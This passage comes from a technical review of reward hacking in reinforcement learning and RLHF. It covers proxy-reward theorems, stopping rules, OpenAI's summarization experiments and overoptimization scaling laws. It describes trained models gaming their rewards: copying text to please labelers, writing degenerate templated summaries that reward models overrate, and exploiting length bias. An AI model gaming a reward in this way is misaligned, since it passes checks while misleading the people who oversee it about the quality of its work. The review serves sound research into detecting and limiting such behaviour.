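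where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. This is the same trade-off as the KL penalty in RLHF, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, except that $P$ is a distribution over whole policies instead of responses.

They prove that for any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure $\lambda$ at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. The proof uses the proxy $U = cV + \text{noise}$, in which the noise is independent of V and a small $c$ keeps the information low. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average true reward at first increases at the rate

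$$c \times \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V)\big]$$

where the variance is taken across the starting policies. This is positive, so light pressure helps. If half the policies are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the variance is 1/4. With $c = 0.1$, a pressure of 0.2 then adds about 0.005 to the average true reward.

Under full optimization pressure, the bound from the previous theorem applies, and a proxy with too few bits leads to catastrophe. An agent of limited capability can therefore outperform both an uninformed agent and an extremely capable one.

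However, the theorem shows only that some proxy behaves this way. That proxy's errors are pure noise, whereas a proxy with systematic errors can do harm from the first step. A designer also can't use the theorem to decide where to stop. In the best-of-n example above, the best stopping point was around 300 samples, but finding it required knowing how common the exploits were and how much damage they did.

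### A definition of catastrophe

Goldilocks' Law and the bit bound both depend on what counts as catastrophic. In an early version of their work on the bound, Marklund and colleagues compared an agent with a maximally competent one that pursues an unrelated goal. They later decided this was a poor reference point because it requires knowing what such an agent would achieve.

In a separate paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they use two other values. The baseline value $V_\varnothing$ is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V_\perp$ is the expected true reward of a random course of events that has no connection to human preferences. To make this precise, they use the probability distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent with expected true reward $W$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

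$$W \le \eta V_\perp + (1-\eta)V_\varnothing$$

A robot that knocks over a vase lowers $W$ slightly below the baseline, which counts as a catastrophe only if $\eta$ is very small. A catastrophe at $\eta = 1$ means the agent has wiped out all the benefit of human activity and other favorable conditions.

They illustrate the definition with the building game Minecraft. Players have spent a long time building a city, and the baseline is that they continue without an AI. A one-line program can fill the world with random blocks, almost certainly leaving no city. That would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but still better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of spider-shaped buildings. An agent that took random actions would hardly affect the city.

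Because the definition uses an average, an agent can cause rare disasters without counting as catastrophic. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 110 in 99% of deployments but destroys everything in the other 1%, for a value of 0, averages 108.9. It is not catastrophic for any $\eta$.

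## How small differences between reward functions produce very different behavior

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option can change its behavior completely when the scores hardly change. Suppose two routes to the airport score 1.00 and 0.99. The agent always takes the first, but if that route's score drops to 0.98, the agent always takes the second. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyzes such jumps and proves that a bonus for random behavior smooths them out. With a modest bonus, the agent might take the first route 52% of the time before the change and 48% after it. The drawback is that the agent often takes the slightly worse route.

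The jump between routes does no harm, because the routes are almost equally good. The same holds whenever U and V differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Choosing by U instead of V can cost that amount twice, because U may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it favors:

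$$J_V(\pi_V) - J_V(\pi_U) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J_V(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under V, and $\pi_V$ and $\pi_U$ are the optimal policies for V and U. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards range from 0 to 1.

Designers rarely know that a proxy is this accurate everywhere. They may know only that it is right in most cases, or that its average error on some data is small, and the losses can then be much larger. Xu discusses rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A sound argument and a fabricated one get the same score if both reach the correct answer, so a tiny penalty for length can make a model switch entirely to the fabricated argument if it is shorter.

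### Omitted goals and shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that correctly reward some of the attributes people value but omit others. In their model, raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource.

A town divides 100 units of water between farms and households, with $f$ units going to farms and $h$ to households, so $f + h = 100$. The true reward is $V = \ln f + \ln h$, so each extra unit adds less the more water a group already has. The proxy includes only the farms' term, $U = \ln f$.

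| Farms | Households | Proxy reward U | True reward V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

Moving water to the farms helps at first because they have too little, but moving more after an even split does harm. Between the third row and the last, U rises by only 0.1 while V falls by 6.8. As the households' share approaches zero, V falls without limit.

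The optimizer keeps moving water from the households to the farms until the households have none, because each transfer raises U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

That minimum may be tolerable. If V were $\sqrt f + \sqrt h$, the town would end up with a true reward of 10, compared with 12.6 at the start. For losses to be unbounded, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for any level $u$, the feasible states with a true reward of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns or rising costs usually ensure this. If V were instead $f + h$, every division of the water would be worth 100, and the omission would do no harm. They also require that the omitted attributes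 can fall low enough to cause unbounded losses.

The theorem holds for any optimization algorithm that eventually maximizes U, but it depends heavily on the assumption that lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others. That assumption can fail because farms need farmers, who need drinking water. An optimizer that accounted for this would keep supplying some households to maintain crop production, though perhaps only as many as the crops required.

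Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could leave omitted attributes unchanged. This prevents the loss, but in this town it also prevents any improvement because all the water is already in use. Alternatively, people could revise the proxy as conditions change, asking for more farm water at first and stopping the agent at an even split. This works only if the agent acts slowly enough for them to respond.

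### Why almost every proxy is hackable

If leaving things out is risky, a designer might look for a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. By their criterion, mentioned earlier, two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_U(\pi) < J_U(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi')$$

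A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Two policies may still have the same expected proxy reward when one has a higher expected true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives the same points for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

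The first proxy also ranks some policies incorrectly when the robot can behave randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time earns less on average under the proxy (0.9) but more under the true reward (1.9).

To see why this happens in general, it helps to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Its occupancy measure lists the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

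$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The expected return for any reward $R$ is then a weighted sum, $J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta^\pi(s,a)$. Three numbers describe a policy for the cleaning robot, namely the probabilities that it cleans each room. Every policy is therefore a point in a cube, and the eight corners are the deterministic policies, which involve no chance. In larger environments the policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, whose corners are also deterministic policies.

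A reward is a direction in this space, and policies farther along in that direction earn more. Let $\hat U$ and $\hat V$ be the directions of the two rewards, scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. From any point inside the polytope, a policy can move a little way along $d = \hat U - \hat V$. Then

$$\hat U\cdot d = 1-\cos\theta, \qquad \hat V\cdot d = -(1-\cos\theta)$$

so the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls unless $\theta$ is zero. For the cleaning robot, this means cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often.

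Over all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is therefore unhackable if and only if the two are equivalent or at least one is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, as they do when they differ only by potential-based shaping. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return.

Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a small region in which a policy can move in every direction. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does help. If V ranks three policies A, B and C in that order, a proxy can usually rank A first and treat B and C as equal, which makes it unhackable.

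*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the occupancy measures in the finite set must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, and a proxy that distinguishes between the policies either ranks them as V does or reverses that ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, the starting policy and the optimized one. Unhackability then means only that optimization didn't raise one reward while lowering the other.

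Finite sets of policies offer little protection in practice, because gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously. But the impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the misranked policies differ trivially or no training run would move from one to the other. The definition also treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A dishwashing robot's proxy would give no credit for solving climate change, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate the resulting policies before using them.

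### Two rewards 1.5 degrees apart

The amount of true reward lost by optimizing a hackable proxy depends on the shape of the polytope as well as on the angle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an environment in which a slight error leads to the worst possible policy. It has three states, which we can call waiting, preparing and payoff. The reward per step is 0 for waiting, −1 for preparing and a large amount, say 100, for the payoff. An agent trying to leave the waiting state needs 98 steps on average. It can then prepare for any number of steps before it collects the payoff in one step and returns to waiting.

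The best policy spends one step preparing in each cycle. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, an average of 0.99 per step. The worst policy prepares forever and averages −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy U matches V for waiting and the payoff but gives preparing +2 instead of −1. Under U, going through the cycle earns an average of 1.02 per step, while preparing forever earns 2. Preparing forever is therefore the optimal policy under U and the worst under V, although the two rewards differ by only 3 points in one state, on a scale from −1 to 100.

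Human feedback could easily produce this error. People comparing short clips may prefer one that shows preparation because they expect it to lead to a good outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on such choices can learn to treat the expected future benefit as if it were a reward for the present state. The Atari reward models that gave reward for approaching a treasure may have had a similar flaw.

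In this environment, the occupancy measure is the fraction of time spent in each of the three states. All policies lie in a triangle whose corners are waiting forever, preparing forever and going through the cycle. The triangle is extremely flat because no policy can spend more than 1% of its time at the payoff. The fractions always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. After we remove this constant component from U and V, the angle between them is only 1.5 degrees.

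### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. They analyze steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises U fastest, and expect most training algorithms to take a roughly similar path.

The agent starts with a policy in the middle of the triangle, waiting 66% of the time, preparing 33.7% and spending 0.3% at the payoff. Inside the triangle it can move straight along U, and because V points in nearly the same direction, both rewards rise, the proxy from 1.0 to 1.3 and the true reward from about 0 to 0.34. The agent mainly learns to leave the waiting state sooner.

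At that point the path reaches an edge of the triangle. The agent already tries to leave the waiting state at every opportunity, so it can raise U further only by preparing for longer. The path turns and follows the edge to the corner where the agent prepares forever. U rises to 2 and V falls to −1.

When the path reaches a boundary and turns, the new direction sometimes still raises V, and this is more likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller. But a path through a large polytope turns many times. Each turn widens its angle to U, so the risk that V will fall grows as optimization continues.

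### A rule for stopping early

Suppose a designer doesn't know V but knows that its direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of U. If the next step runs at an angle $\varphi$ to U, its angle to V could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The step is safe as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

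$$\frac{J_U(\pi_{i+1}) - J_U(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} \;<\; \sin\theta\;\lVert U\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance in the polytope, and $\lVert U\rVert$ is the length of U after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. (The pseudocode in the 2023 version has the inequality the wrong way round.)

In the example, the first stretch runs parallel to U, so the rule allows training to continue. The edge runs at 89.5 degrees to U. Adding 1.5 degrees gives 91, so training stops at the edge and keeps the true reward of 0.34.

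If the bound on $\theta$ is correct, no step before the stopping point lowers V. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case value across all true rewards of a given size that the bound allows. But if the designer had believed $\theta$ was at most 0.4 degrees, the sum would have been 89.9 degrees and training would have continued to the worst policy.

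Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments: grids, a walk along a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. For each one, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward V, and made ten proxies by mixing in growing amounts of the other. They then optimized each proxy at increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure counts even tiny declines and depends on which environments and proxies they sampled, so we can't infer from it how often designers' actual mistakes have this effect.

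The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The median loss was close to zero in the randomly generated worlds and over 40% in the cliff environment. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. About four in five runs had no decline to prevent, so stopping early often lost reward without any benefit.

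Using the rule on a large model would also require estimating the occupancy measure and the angle $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgments. The rule makes most sense when a decline in the true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Small average error on the training data

Developers usually know a learned reward's average error on a set of labeled responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which this error is tiny and optimization still fails. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for the bad one. The reward model scores the good response correctly but gives the bad one +1.

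The average error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.002. As with the rare exploits in the previous section, a test on a sample of those responses could easily miss the problem.

Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\lambda U}$, where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The reward error is the same at every $\lambda$ and matters only for the bad response, but the policy gives that response 13% of the time at $\lambda = 5$ and 96% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. The KL divergence at $\lambda = 10$ is 6.4 nats, well within the range of the summarization policies described earlier.

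Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove when a small error does guarantee a good policy. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the labeled responses, and let $J$ be the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. Then

$$J(\pi_V) - J(\pi_U) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(V-U)$$

where $\pi_V$ and $\pi_U$ are now the optimal policies with the penalty included. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under an optimized policy and its probability in the labeled data. It has to cover the optimal policies for U, for V and for every blend of the two.

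If the labels come from the starting policy, $C$ is 957, because optimization raises the probability of the bad response from 0.1% to 96%. The variance of the error is 0.004, and at $\lambda = 10$ the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below 19. The actual loss is 1.6. If half the labeled responses were bad, $C$ would be at most 2, and the same variance would guarantee a loss of at most 0.04. A small error variance therefore guarantees a small loss when the labeled data include enough of the responses that the optimized policy will favor.

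Limiting the KL divergence makes this condition easier to meet because, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) points out, the data then need to cover only policies near the starting one, rather than all possible policies. Coverage still isn't always enough. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that when learned estimates of the final reward guide text generation in several steps, a low mean squared error in those estimates doesn't suffice, even under both the starting policy and the optimal one. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports from earlier work that, given enough coverage, a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting reward fails.

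Developers can't sample from the final policy before they have trained it, so Dandapanthula and colleagues choose responses to label by how likely each could become under any plausible correction of the current reward model. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's responses are bad, these consist of 100 different responses, and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. After 70,000 labels on the starting policy's responses, about half of the 100 would still be missing from the data, and the policy trained at $\lambda = 10$ would give bad responses 92% of the time. Their method would have a 95% chance of finding all 100 with about 1,500 labels. The difference should be smaller for real reward models, because a label on one bad response usually also changes the scores of similar ones.

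## Overoptimization in training language models to summarize

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to write summaries, and had people judge the results. The first project showed how a policy can exploit the habits of the people who label its outputs. In the second, OpenAI also tested how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before people start to like its summaries less.

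### Models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four summaries of each text. The largest runs used 60,000 such choices.

Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time for posts and 98% of the time for articles. Labelers slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text, choosing them over the trained model's for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

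Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because the models chose what to copy. Summaries began with the first three words of the text for 28% of all posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that began with "hi" or something similar. GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any fine-tuning, so this isn't evidence that the reward model had learned to reward anything beyond copying.

The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text, but didn't mention copying. Copying from the text is an easy way to satisfy these instructions. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the trained model's summaries of posts were accurate, compared with 6 for GPT-2 before this training and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. For news articles, 29 of the trained model's summaries were accurate.

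Accuracy explains why the copier beat the other models, but not why it beat people so easily. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A copied sentence takes seconds to verify, while a paraphrase requires careful reading. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. These rates are only weak evidence that labelers shared a shortcut, because the 38% has a margin of about 5 points. If the explanation is right, much of the error came from the difference between what the labelers chose and what the researchers wanted, as with the robot hand, and a reward model that predicted the labelers' choices perfectly would also have favored copying.

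### A reward with the wrong sign

A bug in the same project had a much worse result. In a separate task, the model had to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably canceled for the penalty:

$$-\Big(U + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big) = -U - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

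The model therefore learned to write the continuations that labelers would like least, in fluent English. The researchers had instructed labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

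From the first step, the reward was contrary to what the designers wanted, so this was not overoptimization. But it shows that the KL penalty keeps a model's output fluent without protecting its content. In another run, the researchers removed the penalty and used the scores of a program that detects positive sentiment as the reward. The model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

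### Why fresh labels mattered

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, labelers judged only summaries by the original GPT-2, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, labelers kept judging summaries by the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. With 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the offline one on 64% of posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of articles. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

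A likely reason is that GPT-2's summaries were rarely accurate. The offline labelers were mostly choosing among inaccurate summaries, so the reward model was trained on few of the accurate ones it was supposed to reward. For the fiction tasks, 5,000 offline labels worked as well as 5,000 online ones. Ziegler and colleagues note that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples, so the reward model probably had less to learn for those tasks.

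The size of the advantage is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 30,000 labels beat the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a 6.3% higher win rate on Reddit summaries with a reward model that changes during training than with a frozen one. That method also gives the reward model information from the policy, so the gain isn't due to fresh human labels alone. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

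Labeling a policy's exploits may also lead it to slightly different ones. A commenter on *on learning to summarize*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, had used OpenAI's 2019 code to train a model that wrote music. The commenter let the policy drift far from its starting point and labeled the strange results, hoping to improve the reward model, but the policy kept finding similar outputs.

Online labeling also made quality control harder. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had often gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed this setup for their failure to notice and penalize copying. They recommended collecting labels in large batches and freezing the reward model between batches.

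### Better labels and better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice in 2020. They dropped news articles from training and used 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 contractors as labelers. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and sometimes called them to discuss disagreements. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The researchers credit these procedures for the 77% agreement with labelers mentioned earlier.

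The researchers trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, using the 64,832 comparisons described earlier. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it was 70%, or 65% after correcting for length. OpenAI explains that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the policies learned to write nearly to the maximum length. Later chat models show a similar length bias.

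Copying no longer explained the success. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored 46% on a measure of how much of a summary's wording comes from the post, slightly below the 49% scored by the supervised model of the same size.

nostalgebraist objects that the final judges were apparently the same people who had labeled the training data. A model trained to please certain people will naturally please them more than a model that never saw their judgments. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with supervised models. However, in these final evaluations the labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, exactly as often as with one another, so there is no sign of a private standard like the one suspected in 2019. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced the gains with openly available models. They used GPT-3.5 as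 the judge, and again found that larger models did better.

### Pushing the reward model too far

To test how much optimization a reward model could withstand, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters. The policies differed only in the strength of the KL penalty, with a weaker penalty allowing more optimization.

Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Differences in score translate into predicted preferences, so the researchers could check these predictions against the labelers' actual preferences at each level of optimization.

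The summaries improved with light optimization against the reward model. As optimization continued, people's actual preference for the summaries fell while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, until the two were negatively correlated. This is overoptimization as defined earlier, with human judgments standing in for the true reward.

OpenAI reports that the best summaries, at the turning point, had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Almost no human-written summary in the dataset scored higher, so the reward model's scores beyond that level had little basis.

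The earlier reward model's training data supports the same conclusion. It contained about 47,000 comparisons, of which only about 2,600 included a summary by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. That policy was 1.8 nats from its starting point, and no best-of-n policy in the data was further than 3.2 nats from its own. The most heavily optimized policy in the experiment reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, this makes each token about 180 times as likely, on a geometric average, as under the starting policy.

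Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries by the 250-nat policy. One is of a post by a 28-year-old who likes doing flips on a snowboard and asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The post mentions no logistical reasons, and the summary leaves out the question. A moderately optimized policy wrote a clear summary of the same post that included the question.

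The other seven summaries follow nearly the same template. Someone stubbornly does something despite a compromise or another reason not to, this is "negatively effecting" one or more areas of life, and the writer wants to change a "dumbass" policy, attitude or behavior. All eight contain the misspelling "thoght" and end with a plea that includes "pls". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, so the policy was still using its input, but it wrote in a style that the reward model greatly overrated.

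These summaries are clearly worse than ordinary ones. Errors unrelated to summary quality could not have caused this, so the reward model probably overrated certain kinds of bad text.

The experiment covers one task, an early reward model and a small number of policies, so the point at which preference began to fall can't be assumed to hold for other systems. That point also shifted when the reward model was trained on better data. The final reward model learned from about 12,000 additional comparisons, which included summaries by policies trained against the earlier one. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy that won 61% of comparisons was trained against this final version and ended 18.0 nats from its start. Measuring the curve in more detail would have required many more human judgments. Later researchers avoided that expense by using a large reward model as the judge, which let them fit formulas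 to the rise and fall.

### Small errors for training to amplify

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their final reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was clearly better, and the models mostly did well. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which other people preferred it.

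The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, which the average does not show. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model favored the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the model and people both favored the edited version 89% of the time.

Other pairs were artificial. The table shows how often each reward model gave the better summary the higher score.

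| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary of an embarrassing story | The same with "What should I do?" at the end | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The stories in the last row came from a forum where people share mishaps and don't ask for advice, so the closing question was unnecessary. The smaller reward model still favored it about two-thirds of the time. Most posts in the dataset came from forums where people do ask for advice, so a closing question was usually appropriate, and the reward model had apparently learned to favor one everywhere. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much more likely to wrongly favor a repeated title.

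Training can greatly amplify even a mild bias of this kind. Suppose a needless question adds 0.5 points to a summary's score, so that the reward model predicts people will prefer the version with the question 62% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, ideal training would then raise the share of summaries with the question from one in 1,000 to 96%, the same increase as for the rare bad response in the previous section.

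The pleas for help at the end of all eight degenerate summaries may come from the same error, since that policy also trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers also describe those summaries as long, which fits the length bias. But they ran these tests on later reward models, and the tests don't explain "thoght" or "dumbass".

### Word overlap as a reward

Before learned rewards, researchers often trained summarizers to maximize ROUGE, a family of metrics that count how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is easy to compute, but a model can easily exploit it because a summary can score well by containing the right words in an order that makes little sense.

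*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone. The model scored highest on two versions of the metric, but in a test with 100 news articles, people found its summaries the least readable of those compared. Many ended in short, cut-off sentences. Combining ROUGE with the usual training on human-written text fixed this and produced the most readable summaries. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly found that summaries from a model trained on ROUGE often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text.

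Training on a reward learned from human ratings can produce summaries that people rate higher, even if their ROUGE scores are lower. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), people gave summaries from a system trained on such a reward an average rating of 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. The system rated 1.66 had the highest ROUGE scores of the three.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with three reward models under increasing optimization. They applied best-of-n to the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, with n up to 2,048, and labelers compared the selected summaries with the human-written ones. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and its best result was substantially lower. Quality also fell much faster with further selection by ROUGE, although best-of-2,048 is only 6.6 nats from the starting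 policy. ROUGE did worse even though it compares each candidate with a human-written summary of the same post.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from about 70% to 62%. Much of that decline probably occurred because the pairs were harder to judge, since labelers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on the same policy's summaries.

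## Measured curves of true reward against optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges to trace the rise and fall of true reward in more detail than the summarization experiments could.

### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues' gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow written instructions. They defined its score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They excluded two smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance.

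They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimization increased. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. All scores are shifted so that the starting policy averages 0, and gold scores are scaled to a variance of 1.

The results are clear only when averaged over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it gave the highest score to one about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34.

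### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance. For example, moving the mean of a standard normal distribution by $\delta$ produces a divergence of $\delta^2/2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a shift of at most $\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) studies this square-root upper bound on the proxy reward and extends it to the true reward, with an additional term for the proxy's errors.

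The average gold score follows a different law for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

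For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws per prompt, and returns to 0 at 25 nats. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion draws per prompt, so in this case nobody would lose the whole gain by using best-of-n.

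For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, and the peak lies at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

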